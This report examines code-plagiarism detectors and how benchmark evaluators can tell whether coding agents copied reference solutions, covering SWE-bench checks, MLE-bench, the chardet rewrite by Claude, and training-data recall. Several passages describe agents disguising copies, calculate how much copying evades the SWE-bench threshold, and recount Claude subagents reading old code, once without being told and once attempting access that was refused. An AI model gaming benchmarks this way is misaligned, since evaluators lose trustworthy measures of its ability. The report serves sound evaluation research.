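Dolos combines ideas from both tools. *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos* (Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues, 2024) explains that Dolos builds a syntax tree for each file with tree-sitter, which has parsers for more than 130 languages. It masks names, comments and string contents, writes the tree out as a sequence of tokens, and selects fingerprints from that sequence by winnowing. According to asawo's *Measuring code similarity*, the default window is 17 hashes, so Dolos is certain to find any shared run of k + 16 tokens.

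The tree gives Dolos details that JPlag's default tokens leave out, such as the structure inside an expression. But Dolos compares sequences rather than counting edits between trees as TSED does, so an edit in the middle of a copied passage still splits the match in two.

### How small edits break a match

*Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this weakness with a short Java function that loops over the numbers from 0 to n − 1 and prints each one's square root plus one.

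```java
printRoots(int n) {
  for (int i=0; i<n; i++) {
    double d = sqrt(i);
    d++;
    println(d);
  }
}
```

The disguised version prints the same numbers, but it uses a `while` loop instead of a `for` loop and adds the 1 inside the print statement.

```java
printRoots(int n) {
  int i = 0;
  while (i < n) {
    double d = sqrt(i);
    println(++d);
    i++;
  }
}
```

Each version becomes a sequence of 11 tokens, in which "apply" stands for a call to another function:

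| Version | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Original | method start, variable, loop start, variable, assign, variable, apply, assign, apply, loop end, method end |
| Disguised | method start, variable, variable, loop start, variable, apply, apply, assign, assign, loop end, method end |

Maisch and colleagues find four matching runs of two tokens each. They explain that with a minimum match length of 3, the detector would discard all four and report a similarity of 0%. However, their sequences also share a run of three tokens (variable, loop start, variable), which greedy string tiling would find, giving a score of 27%. The score drops to 0% at a minimum length of 4, which is still far below JPlag's default of 9.

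| Minimum match length | Tokens in tiles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 11 | 100% |
| 2 | 7 of 11 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| 4 or more | 0 of 11 | 0% |

Both versions contain exactly the same 11 tokens in a different order, which is why a minimum length of 1 gives a perfect score.

To restore the match, Maisch and colleagues put both programs into one standard form before comparing them. If a tool turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop and moves short calculations to the place where the program uses their result, both versions become:

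```java
printRoots(int n) {
  int i = 0;
  while (i < n) {
    println(sqrt(i++) + 1);
  }
}
```

The token sequences are now identical.

Nocte represents a program as a graph that combines the syntax tree with the order of evaluation and the dependencies between statements. It applies 14 rewriting rules to this graph, one at a time, wherever they fit. One rule replaces `for` loops, another removes variables that the program uses only once, and another swaps the two branches of an `if` statement whose condition is negated. Nocte also deletes code that has no effect and puts independent statements in a fixed order. Then it converts the graph into tokens and passes them to JPlag.

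Nocte can undo only the edits it has rules for, and its current rules are for Java. Standardising also removes differences between programs that were written independently. If one programmer prefers `for` and another prefers `while`, Nocte makes their loops look the same.

### Choosing the minimum match length

The minimum match length prevents false positives by excluding short matches that unrelated programs often share. A minimum of 1 gives the right answer for `printRoots` but is too low in practice. Nearly every program contains variables, assignments and loops, so almost any two programs of similar length would get a high score. Short runs such as "variable, assign, apply" are common too.

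A high minimum match length causes false negatives because it makes copying easier to hide. If a tool ignores matches shorter than M tokens, a copier has to change at least one token in every M to avoid a match. In a 900-token program, that takes 100 well-placed changes if M is 9, but only 45 if M is 20.

Prechelt and colleagues tried values from 3 to 40. Low values produced spurious matches, and high values missed copied passages. They concluded that any fixed value is a compromise, but that moderate departures from the best one did little harm. Schleimer and colleagues reported a sharper boundary. For each type of document, they found a value of k at which matches were probably due to copying, while a slightly smaller k produced many obvious false positives. However, they based this on an informal look at sample results, not a formal experiment.

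Sağlam and Schmid describe a method called subsequence match merging that reduces the trade-off. It repeatedly joins neighbouring matches across small gaps until no more can be joined. It is meant for fragments like those in `printRoots`, where the short matches occur in the same order in both versions with only a token or so between them. The method doesn't require knowing which edits caused the gaps.

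### A ten-line patch in a large file

Lecturers use these tools on whole programs that students wrote from scratch. A coding agent usually changes a few lines in existing files, which makes the scores much harder to interpret.

Comparing whole files is almost useless. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and the task requires 12 new ones. Two agents that write completely different fixes still share the original 1,000 tokens, so JPlag gives them a score of about 2,000/2,024, or 98.8%, while a perfect copy gets 100%. A cutoff of 50%, which worked well for Prechelt and colleagues' student programs, would flag every agent.

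JPlag's default tokens also miss some fixes because they leave out the operators inside expressions. If the bug is a `<` that should be `<=`, the file has the same tokens before and after the repair, so an agent that changed nothing would match the reference solution perfectly. Small repairs like this are common in SWE-bench Verified.

Evaluators could avoid this problem by comparing only the code each patch adds. With MOSS, they could submit the file from the base commit as instructor-provided code, so that matches with it don't count. But a fix that only deletes lines leaves nothing to compare, and this method may also discard new code that repeats a pattern from elsewhere in the file. A tool that needs complete programs, such as JPlag's Java parser, must still read the whole file before evaluators can select the tokens from the changed lines.

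The remaining code may be too short to compare reliably. JPlag extracted only 12 tokens from the ten-line character counter, so a ten-line patch may produce about as many. With a minimum match length of 9, changing any one of the six middle tokens leaves no run long enough to count, and the score drops from 100% to 0%. Changing one of the other six leaves the score between 75% and 92%, so the result depends more on where the edit falls than on how much the agent copied. Evaluators could lower the minimum to 4, but then ordinary code would match by chance.

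JPlag made mistakes even on programs several times as long. In one of Prechelt and colleagues' sets, the programs averaged 43 lines and the exercise left little room for variation, as many bug fixes do. JPlag flagged 11 pairs, of which only 4 were copies, and missed 2 other copied pairs. It made no mistakes on two sets of programs that averaged 236 and 263 lines. But the short set had only 6 copied pairs, and Prechelt and colleagues weren't certain that those students had copied.

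Ten lines can contain enough information to identify a source if their structure is unchanged. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) took fragments of known programs and used winnowing to search for the source among 100,000 snippets. In half the tests, they randomly renamed some of the frequent words in the fragment. A search scored 100% if it ranked the true source first, 50% if second, 33% if third, and so on. The average score was 20% for fragments of 7 tokens, 68% for 30 tokens and 91% for 120 tokens (about 11 lines). These tokens are much finer than JPlag's, and winnowing ran on short strings of characters, so each line contained far more to match.

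Evaluators of coding agents have a harder problem because two patches for the same bug edit the same function, call the same library and may need the same condition, whereas most of the 100,000 snippets had nothing to do with the fragment. A search can rank the true source first without showing whether an agent copied it or wrote similar code independently.

Differences in length can also hide a complete copy. Suppose the reference solution has 30 tokens, and an agent copies all of them into a patch of 270 tokens that also adds tests and helper functions. JPlag's formula gives a similarity of 60/300, or 20%. Evaluators can avoid this by measuring containment, the share of the reference solution's fingerprints that also occur in the agent's patch. Containment would be 100% here. Schleimer and colleagues point out that winnowing can measure containment because longer texts get more fingerprints.

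Evaluators then have to decide how high a score must be before they suspect copying. Prechelt and colleagues found that a fixed cutoff of 50% was about as good as any on their data, but Sağlam and Schmid argue that no cutoff suits every collection of programs. Dolos estimates a cutoff from the scores. It assumes that all the files answer the same assignment, that the scores of independent files cluster in the lower half of the scale, and that the scores of copies cluster near the top. It then places the cutoff where the two groups meet.

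Comparing one agent's patch with one reference solution produces a single score, so there are no groups of scores to separate. To set a cutoff this way for a benchmark task, evaluators would need many other patches for the same task, including some from programmers or agents that had no access to the solution.

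## How much rewriting hides a copy from these tools?

In the `printRoots` example, two small edits cut JPlag's score to 0% at its default settings. Most programs are much longer, so hiding a copy takes many such edits. Sağlam and Schmid measured how far the score falls when software makes the edits. Their experiment includes over four million comparisons between pairs of programs.

### Three ways of disguising a copy

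The experiment used six sets of programs by university students, four in Java and two in C++. Each set contains answers to one assignment, and the average program length ranges from 85 lines in one set to 1,529 in another. Sağlam and Schmid removed known cases of copying so that the remaining pairs could represent independent work. Then they made disguised copies. Software inserted dead code (statements that don't affect the result) into some and refactored others, changing their structure but not their behaviour. GPT-4 rewrote the rest in response to 15 differently worded requests.

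The table gives JPlag's median similarity without any defences. The last three columns compare each copy with its source.

| Set | Programs | Unrelated pairs | Dead code inserted | Refactored | GPT-4 rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROGpedia-19 (Java) | 27 | 5% | 11% | 19% | 55% |
| PROGpedia-56 (Java) | 28 | 0% | 20% | 18% | 67% |
| TicTacToe (Java) | 626 | 6% | 5% | 14% | 28% |
| BoardGame (Java) | 434 | 16% | 19% | 35% | not tested |
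| Homework-1 (C++) | 59 | 10% | 19% | not tested | 20% |
| Homework-5 (C++) | 18 | 12% | 19% | not tested | 41% |

Adding dead code lowered the scores most. In TicTacToe, a typical copy with dead code looked slightly less like its source than two unrelated student programs looked like each other. The two C++ sets probably have the same score because the software that modified them stops adding code once JPlag's score falls below a target.

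GPT-4 hid copies least well by median score, but its results varied widely. The middle half of the TicTacToe rewrites scored from 11% to 61%. The assignment affected the scores more than the wording of the request did. GPT-4's rewrites can also pass for ordinary human code, an advantage the scores don't measure, whereas a person who opens a file full of pointless statements will notice them.

However, GPT-4 sometimes changed what the program did. This matters for benchmarks because an agent gets no credit for a disguised copy that fails the hidden tests.

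### Two defences

Sağlam and Schmid repeated the comparisons with two defences added to JPlag, first separately and then together. The first, token sequence normalisation, uses a dependence graph to remove dead code and put the remaining statements in a standard order before JPlag compares the programs. The second, subsequence match merging, joins neighbouring matches after the comparison.

| Disguise | No defence | Normalisation | Match merging | Both |
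|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code, Java | 5–20% | 97–100% | 22–58% | 97–100% |
| Dead code, C++ | 19% | 39–43% | 39–41% | 74–75% |
| Refactoring | 14–35% | 13–34% | 25–43% | 25–41% |
| GPT-4 rewrite | 20–67% | 15–69% | 23–84% | 19–83% |

Each range runs from the lowest median of any set to the highest. Normalisation almost completely cancels the effect of dead code in the Java programs, and the two defences together recover most of the lost similarity in the C++ ones. Normalisation doesn't help against refactoring or rewriting by GPT-4, because neither relies mainly on useless or reordered statements.

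Match merging helps a little against every disguise. It raised the median score of GPT-4's rewrites by 3 to 19 percentage points. But unrelated programs also have short matches with small gaps between them, so their scores rose too, by 1 to 7 points. In Homework-1, the rewrites gained 3.2 points and the unrelated pairs 2.7, so they were about as hard to tell apart as before. The gains on the three Java sets were larger, though still small to medium by the statistical measure Sağlam and Schmid used.

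The defences also make dead code easier to notice. In a further test on 20 C++ programs, the software kept inserting code until the score fell to 25%. With both defences on, the typical program grew to more than four times its original length, so evaluators could spot such a patch by its size alone.

A GPT-4 rewrite is harder to undo because it mixes many kinds of change. Software that inserts or refactors code uses a limited list of operations, and a defence can target each one. GPT-4 made different changes to different programs, even when given the same request.

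### Why a fixed cutoff is unreliable

These results are medians rather than counts of copies caught and missed, because counting requires a cutoff score. Many studies choose one and treat every pair above it as detected, which Sağlam and Schmid consider fundamentally flawed. Typical scores differ so much between sets of programs that researchers can pick a sensible cutoff only after seeing the results, and they may then pick one that favours their own tool. Counts also don't show how clearly each copy stood out.

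The medians in the table show that a single cutoff can work badly across two assignments. At 15%, JPlag would flag more than half of the unrelated pairs in BoardGame and miss more than half of the refactored copies in TicTacToe.

Sağlam and Schmid instead measure the gap between the median similarity of copies and that of unrelated pairs. This is a fair way to compare defences, but it can make detection sound easier than it is. For GPT-4's TicTacToe rewrites, the gap is 22 points, but a cutoff of 10% would still flag about a quarter of the 188,805 unrelated pairs, or some 47,000, and could miss nearly a quarter of the rewrites. An evaluator who has to judge a single run needs a cutoff, whereas a lecturer can work down the ranked list instead.

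### Programs that GPT-4 wrote independently

GPT-4 also wrote 50 programs for each of three assignments from the description alone. For TicTacToe, these programs had a median similarity of 21% to each other. GPT-4's rewrites scored 28% against their sources, and the students' programs scored 6% against each other.

The 28% is the similarity between a copy and the human program it came from, while the 21% is the similarity between two programs by the same model that were not copied from each other. Neither figure measures how closely an independent GPT-4 program resembles a student's, which is what an evaluator would most want to know when a person wrote the reference solution.

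Still, the least similar quarter of the TicTacToe rewrites scored 11% or less, lower than about three quarters of the pairs of independent GPT-4 programs. In a list ranked by similarity, those copies would come below thousands of independent pairs. The difference was clearer in the two PROGpedia sets, where the rewrites scored 55% and 67% and the independent programs scored 20% and 33%.

The similarity between independent programs matters most if a model also wrote the reference solution. If a project's maintainers used a model to write the official fix, and an agent running on the same model later solves the task without looking up that fix, the two patches may resemble each other more than two people's would.

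Sağlam and Schmid found this resemblance useful for detecting AI-written homework. With both defences on, the 158 most similar TicTacToe pairs, out of 220,780, included 45 of the 50 GPT-4 programs. An evaluator who treated a high rank as proof of copying would wrongly flag many of these programs as copies, since GPT-4 wrote each one separately.

### How much Nocte helps

Nocte puts both programs into a standard form before JPlag compares them. Maisch and colleagues tested it on the same four Java sets. With Nocte, the median score for refactored copies was 76 to 92 points higher than for unrelated pairs, compared with a gap of 23 to 39 points with match merging. For copies with dead code, Nocte's gap was 80 to 99 points, about the same as with normalisation.

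The software that disguised the copies used only kinds of refactoring that Nocte has rules for, so the refactoring result doesn't show how well Nocte would handle other kinds. Maisch and colleagues did build the disguising software and Nocte separately, with different technologies, so Nocte still had to recognise the changes in unfamiliar code. Nocte also made unrelated programs look slightly more alike, mainly in the two larger sets.

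Nocte made almost no difference against GPT-4's rewrites on any of the three sets tested, and match merging did slightly better. The fourth set, BoardGame, was left out because its programs were too long for GPT-4. GPT-4 produced the rewrites from 16 requests, which Maisch and colleagues had selected from nearly 50 because they changed the programs most.

Maisch and colleagues found that GPT-4 had changed loops, used different algorithms and called library functions in the rewritten programs. They could give Nocte more rules for loops, but they consider the other changes outside its scope. For example, a rule could not restore the original loop from the one-line version of `clean_isbn`, because nothing of that loop remains.

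Sağlam and Schmid warn against extending plagiarism tools to catch complete reimplementations. Independent solutions to the same assignment are also type 4 clones, so the extended tools might lead lecturers to punish honest students.

### What students do when asked to hide a copy

Software can make hundreds of edits without getting tired or bored, so these experiments may be a poor guide to how people disguise code. Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Criminal Minds* with first-term computer science students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany and KTH in Sweden. They gave each student a working Java program of about 340 to 380 lines for the game Dots and Boxes and asked them to make it unrecognisable without breaking it. The students could use any tools, including language models.

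The students were volunteers, not people caught cheating, and they tended to be stronger programmers than their classmates. But the researchers knew for certain that all 35 programs were copies and which of five originals each came from, whereas labels in ordinary collections of student plagiarism are often incomplete or wrong.

Most of the copies remained very similar to their originals, with a median similarity of 79% at KIT and 70% at KTH. Independent solutions to the same task scored no more than 26% against each other. Only three of the 35 copies fell below that level, and only one of those three worked correctly. Every copy that scored below 50% took its author at least an hour.

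The researchers sorted the changes by hand, using logs that 26 participants kept. Of 213 changes, 62 were renamings, which JPlag ignores. But 16 of the 26 participants also reported changing the program's logic or completely rewriting parts of it, the deepest level of change on the researchers' scale. In fifteen logs, participants mentioned a language model, usually ChatGPT, but not which version. Code from the models was often faulty, although some of the least similar copies were partly model-generated.

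Many students thus made at least one deep change and still had a high score, presumably because they left most of the program unchanged. An agent that copies a ten-line fix may have to rewrite only one function. It can also do the rewriting in minutes, while the students took an hour or more, and run the project's tests to check that the result works.

A copier may also take only the idea. Maisch and colleagues cite a study of a competitive programming course in which students got an approach from ChatGPT and then wrote the program themselves. The plagiarism tools did not detect this. An agent can do the same by reading the maintainers' published fix and then writing its own version.

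### Newer models

The GPT-4 scores probably underestimate how well a current agent could disguise a copy if asked to. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and in more than 50 attempts, Sağlam and Schmid could not get it to produce a valid rewrite of three programs, each over 300 lines long. Current agents can test their code, correct their mistakes and rewrite entire libraries.

An agent may not disguise a copy if nobody asks it to. A matching tool should easily find word-for-word copies like those on SWE-Bench Pro, unless the patch is very short.

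### The chardet dispute

A dispute over the Python library chardet shows that a low similarity score may do little to settle whether code was copied when a recent model does the rewriting. Chardet detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. In March 2026, Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, released version 7.0.0 under the more permissive MIT licence. This version was a complete rewrite that he made in five days with Anthropic's Claude.

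*Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* (Willison, 2026) quotes both Pilgrim and Blanchard. Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, however complete the rewrite was, because the people behind it knew the old code too well. In a proper clean-room rewrite, one team reads the old program and describes what it does, and another team writes the new program from that description without seeing the old code.

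Blanchard agreed that his rewrite had no such separation. But he argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code isn't derived from old code, and that he could show his wasn't by comparing the two versions. JPlag's maximum similarity between version 7.0.0 and the previous release was 1.29%. Most earlier releases scored between 80% and 93%.

In a later post, Blanchard gave the average similarity as 0.04% and the maximum as 1.30%. Both figures describe the whole project, not individual files, and come from the same 47 matching tokens. The maximum divides the matching tokens by the length of the shorter version. The average is lower because it uses the combined length of both versions, and the old version had about 293,000 lines, mostly generated data.

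The maximum similarity is the better figure here, because adding material to a copy can lower the average. Version 6.0.0 kept the old detection code but added a lot of other material. Its average similarity to version 5.2.0 was 3.3%, while the maximum was 80%.

The 47 tokens in version 7.0.0 came from import statements, the set-up of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that happened to have the same token pattern as some unrelated code. Blanchard also ran Copydetect, which uses winnowing to score each file. The highest score was 59%, for a three-line file that starts the program and looks much the same in any Python package. The more meaningful overlaps were in a file that scored 10%. They included a table of equivalent encodings and a method of counting zero bytes, both of which Blanchard attributes to the nature of the task.

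These results are good evidence that Claude did not reproduce long passages of the old code. Blanchard also says the new version runs 12 steps one after another, while the old one ran dozens of detectors in parallel. The new version may therefore be as independent as he says.

But the scores alone can't prove that. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) points out that anyone can ask a model to reimplement a program in a different style, and similarity checkers will treat the result as new. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, the similarity would be low, but most people would still say the translation came from chardet.

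### What Claude read during the rewrite

In his first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard said that he had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source code, and had told Claude not to base anything on LGPL-licensed code. He later published the transcripts of his sessions with Claude, along with a list of each time Claude tried to read the old code or did read it.

On the first day, a subagent that Claude had started for part of the work tried twice to list the contents of folders containing the old code, and Blanchard refused permission both times. Later he himself told Claude to consult three old files, which contained classifications of encodings, a script for preparing training data, and a table linking encodings to languages. He had written nearly all of their code. Claude also read an old file to check how programs call the library, so that it could compare the speed and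 accuracy of different versions.

Blanchard considers another incident the most serious. He had asked Claude to make the new version accept some of the old version's options. Without being told to, Claude's subagents read all 567 lines of the old file `universaldetector.py` to see how those options worked. The new detection code was already two days old, so this can't have influenced its original design. According to Blanchard's list, Claude never opened the files with the old version's core detection methods.

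Claude had learned about those methods from its training data. When Blanchard asked it to describe the old library from memory, it explained the design in detail, though it got the relationships between some components wrong and invented names for others. The transcripts can't show how much of this knowledge went into the new code.

Legal commentators have mostly sided with Blanchard. Willison quotes Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current LGPL and saw no basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to use the LGPL. Fontana noted that nobody had identified any protected material from the old versions in the new one. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this analysis is probably right under copyright law. Willison leans towards accepting the rewrite but finds the arguments on both sides credible.

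Comparing the old and new code helps to answer the copyright question, which is largely about whether protected parts of the old code survive in the new. But a benchmark rule against looking up the solution restricts what the agent reads. If chardet had been a benchmark task with such a rule, JPlag's 1.3% alone would have given an evaluator no reason to suspect Claude, even though the transcripts show it consulting at least five files from the old version.

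## How often does independent work look copied?

Patches can match the reference solution even when nobody suspects copying. In November 2025, the SWE-bench team checked patches from the agents on its public leaderboards and found that about one in fifteen of those submitted for SWE-bench Verified was identical to the reference.

### The SWE-bench check

A patch is divided into hunks. Each hunk contains some changed lines and usually up to three unchanged lines on either side, which show where the change belongs. Suppose `clean_isbn` should remove spaces as well as hyphens, and the reference solution consists of this hunk:

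```diff
 def clean_isbn(text):
     digits = ""
     for ch in text:
-        if ch != "-": digits += ch
+        if ch not in "- ": digits += ch
     return digits
```

The team's script ignores any files that the reference solution doesn't edit, so extra tests or notes in other files make no difference. It also drops comment lines that either patch adds. It then reports a match only if the agent's patch contains every hunk of the reference solution word for word, including the unchanged lines.

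If an agent made the change above and put a comment on the line before it, its code would still match. The code would not match if the agent renamed `ch` to `c`, wrote the two characters in the other order, or added a docstring to the function. Renaming one variable is therefore enough to hide a copy from this script, whereas JPlag would ignore the renaming.

The team ran the script on the submissions to three leaderboards. Lite is a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks.

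| Benchmark | Tasks | Average match rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 6.7% (about 34 tasks) | 0% and 13% |
| Lite | 300 | 4% (12 tasks) | 0% and 11.2% |
| Full SWE-bench | 2,294 | 2.45% (about 56 tasks) | 0% and 4.05% |

The Verified figures exclude one outlier, a submission called Honeycomb, which matched the reference solutions at a rate of 78.7%. The team plans to run the script on all future submissions and ask for an explanation whenever the rate is above 20%.

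Honeycomb's high match rate came from a mistake in its submission. The rate was far higher than the share of tasks Honeycomb had solved. Copying by the agent would not explain that gap, because copied reference solutions should pass the tests. The team found that the uploaded file contained 2,236 answers instead of 500, apparently because somebody had submitted a file meant for the full benchmark. The grader had used only the 500 relevant answers, of which 16 (3.2%) matched. Nearly all of the other 1,736 must have matched to produce the original figure. The team thinks they were probably reference solutions included by accident. It asked Honeycomb's makers for a technical report but got no reply.

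The check found a strange file, but it would miss a moderate amount of real copying. Suppose an agent that normally matches on 6.7% of the 500 Verified tasks copies the reference solution word for word on 25 of them. One or two of those answers would probably have matched anyway, so its total rises from about 34 matches to about 57, or 11%. That is within the range of ordinary submissions and well below the 20% at which the team would ask questions. If the agent would otherwise have failed all 25 tasks, copying has raised its score by 5 percentage points. It could copy about 70 solutions, and gain up to 14 points, before reaching 20%.

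A lower limit would catch more copying but also raise more false alarms, because honest submissions may differ a lot in how often they match the reference solution. If every submission had the same underlying match rate of 6.7%, chance would put about 19 in 20 between 4.5% and 9%. The actual range is much wider, probably in part because agents that solve more tasks have more chances to match. Dividing matches by the number of solved tasks would remove part of this difference. For example, 34 matches are 17% of the successes of an agent that solves 200 tasks, but 8.5% for one that solves 400.

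Evaluators could also look at which tasks match. If half of earlier submissions gave the same one-line answer, another match on that task is very weak evidence of copying. But if an agent matches a 60-line solution that no other submission has matched, that answer deserves investigation even if the agent's overall match rate is normal.

### An earlier check on MLE-bench

OpenAI had used a more tolerant method a year earlier in *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given problem. Many competitors publish notebooks there that combine their code with notes. The benchmark's rules forbid agents to look at these solutions.

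To enforce this rule, Chan and colleagues used Dolos, which ignores renaming, to compare each agent's code with the top 50 notebooks from the same competition. They kept Dolos's default of hashing runs of 23 tokens. They disqualified any attempt that scored over 60% against any notebook and sent it to a person for review.

Chan and colleagues ran the check on every medal-winning submission and found no plagiarism. This is good evidence that no medal-winning agent submitted one of those notebooks nearly unchanged. It provides little evidence about rewritten copies, since GPT-4's rewrites of student programs mostly scored below 60% on JPlag, a comparable tool. An agent could also have copied from a notebook outside the top 50. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that detecting the reuse of only a published solution's general strategy is difficult.

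The benchmark's code still includes the plagiarism detector as an optional extra. The MLE-bench leaderboard has entries up to February 2026, but its instructions call for grading reports and don't require plagiarism check results.

### Why independent fixes match

Many bugs have one obvious fix. In one Django task, the code that checks usernames accepts a name ending in a line break. The reference solution replaces `$` with `\Z` in two search patterns, because `$` also matches just before a final line break. A programmer who knows this might well make the same change. Fixes that only delete code leave even less choice. The reference solution to a task from Astropy, a library for astronomers, only removes one block of code, so any agent that removes the same block will submit the same patch.

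Such tasks are common in SWE-bench Verified, where about a third need a change of only one or two lines. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for the research organisation Epoch AI, say it focuses on simple bug fixes in familiar projects. This may partly explain why the match rate is higher on Verified than on the full benchmark, although the agents on the two leaderboards may also differ in ability.

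A project's house style further limits how a solution can be written. If every function in a file reports errors the same way, a careful agent will follow that pattern, as the maintainers did.

The task description may also contain the answer, as it did for some SWE-Bench Pro tasks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, who read through successful SWE-bench patches and found that the issue or its comments contained the solution in 32.67% of cases. An agent that uses a solution from the task description isn't breaking any rule.

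Models also write code in similar ways, as GPT-4's independently written programs showed, so an independent solution is more likely to match the maintainers' fix if they used a similar model to write it.

### How similarity changes with the length of the task

Exact matching finds only some of the patches that look suspiciously similar to the official fix. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of debugging in distributed systems (programs that run on several machines at once), compared 204 successful patches with the official fixes. Of these, 53 (26%) were strongly similar to the fix: 38 had the same logic in slightly different code, 10 contained part of the fix and nothing else, and 5 contained the whole fix plus other changes. Another 44 had no line in common with the fix.

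The researchers then read the activity logs of all 53 runs. The logs and their other checks gave no strong evidence that the agents had memorised the fixes, though they note they can't rule it out. The 26% is probably the best available estimate of how often a successful patch resembles the official one for innocent reasons, but it may include cases of recall that left no trace in the logs.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, found almost the same rate but interpreted it very differently. They ran three agents on SEC-bench, a set of 300 security flaws in C and C++ programs, and compared the agents' patches with the developers' fixes. On average, 25% of the agents' patches scored above 0.75 on their similarity measure, DiffBLEU, and they classified these as memorised.

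DiffBLEU is a weighted sum of four scores:

S = 0.3 B + 0.3 K + 0.2 T + 0.2 D

B measures how many short runs of tokens the changed lines have in common, and K does the same but gives more weight to keywords such as `if` and `while`. T compares the syntax trees of the code around the change, and D compares how values pass between its variables. Two patches to the same function share much of this surrounding code even when they are written independently. If T and D were both 1, B and K would need to average only 0.58 for the total to exceed 0.75.

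Shen and colleagues tested the measure on 100 pairs of patches labelled by three security researchers. It produced no false positives, and only 1.1% of the pairs it left unflagged were similar. But the researchers had judged whether the patches were substantially similar, not where they came from. If an agent had worked out the developers' fix by itself, flagging it would have counted as correct.

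One of the paper's examples could be independent work that looks copied. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added the same boundary check in the same place as the developers of the image library OpenEXR. It worded the error message differently, added a comment, and changed the limit of a loop. The SWE-bench script would not have reported a match. Codex may have remembered the fix, but adding a boundary check is also the standard way to stop a program from reading or writing past the end of its data.

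The paper offers two more pieces of evidence for memorisation. First, the same models matched the developers' fixes less often, in 11% of cases, when they saw only the faulty function and its immediate context. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents recall more because they see more of the project. But agents also see the error report and can test their work, so they may find the right fix more often. Knowing the project's style might also help them match the developers' fixes.

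The second is that the rate fell to between 0% and 1.4% on PatchBench, the new benchmark they built by moving old flaws into newer versions of each project and changing the nearby code. This would prevent an agent from reusing a remembered patch. However, they also chose flaws whose fix is far from where the program crashes. About 40% of the agents' patches scored 0, which they take to mean that the agents edited the wrong place. An agent that edits the wrong place won't match the reference even if it remembers the fix, so the drop doesn't show how much of the original 25% was due to memory.

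On longer tasks, independent solutions have more room to differ. *SWE Atlas* (2026) asked agents to write tests and to reorganise existing code. The reference solutions for the reorganisation tasks changed 35 to 2,073 lines. Correct submissions had very little in common with the reference solutions.

*E2E-SWE* (2026) gives a clearer picture because it required agents to write whole projects from a specification. For each of 186 tasks, the researchers cut the agent's code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and calculated the share that also occurred in the original project. Eight of the 13 models never scored above 34% on any task. Three others often did:

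| Model | Highest overlap | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |

The eight other models worked from the same specifications, so hints in the text and obvious solutions can't easily explain a 98% overlap. Shared habits are also unlikely to explain it, since the older Claude Opus 4.6 never exceeded 34%. The paper attributes the overlap to training.

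### Recall from training

Training contamination can also produce a match. OpenAI documented several cases of recall in February 2026. Given a task's identifier and part of one sentence from its description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that Django's maintainers had added, along with the right file and function. Without access to the project, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the block that an Astropy fix deletes, including the comment above it. Both models were answering questions designed to elicit recall, so these cases don't show how often it happens while a model works on a task.

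In another case, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter name during ordinary work on a Django task. The hidden tests require this new parameter, `edit_only`, but the task description doesn't explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. It had apparently learned this from the release notes, not the patch.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tried to measure recall across all of SWE-bench Verified. They gave eight models the code just before each passage that the reference solution changes, with no description of the problem, and asked them to continue it. They counted a task as compromised if the model reproduced at least one of the changed passages word for word. The share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus.

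These figures probably include some lucky guesses. Many of the passages are only a line or two long, and a good model may write the correct line because it fits the code before it. A single matching passage was also enough to count, even if the full solution had several.

Liang and colleagues also removed the functions that the reference solution changes and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the models' code also appeared in the reference. The highest score was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects, and 13.9% on issues from other popular projects. An overlap of 14% to 18% may therefore be normal for code that a model is less likely to have memorised, and recall is a plausible explanation for much of the additional overlap on Verified.

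Later models have also memorized details of these tasks. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Human experts revealed each task's description a little at a time and checked whether the model's output included details not yet revealed. For every model, this happened on more than 65% of the Verified tasks. On more than 18% of the tasks, the output included part of the patch or the tests. In the other cases, it included less, such as which file to change or the general idea of the fix.

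Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by rewording the descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering the code, and rewriting some of it without changing what it did. The models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes did not lower their scores on tasks published after the models' release, so the disguise hadn't simply made the work harder. Agents also took more steps in the disguised projects, mostly to navigate the code. Much of the advantage may therefore come from knowing the project, which helps an agent find the bug but doesn't necessarily make its patch match the reference.

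Chan and colleagues had tried a simpler method on MLE-bench in 2024, rewriting the competition descriptions so that a model wouldn't recognise them. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions, compared with 8.5% with the originals. Recall seems to vary a lot between models and benchmarks, so an evaluator can't assume the same amount for every agent.

Recalling the reference solution doesn't guarantee success either. On E2E-SWE, Claude Opus 5's solve rate was only 9.6 percentage points higher on tasks where its code overlapped with the original by more than 50% than on the other tasks. Claude Fable 5's solve rate was practically the same in both groups.

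### Recall or retrieval?

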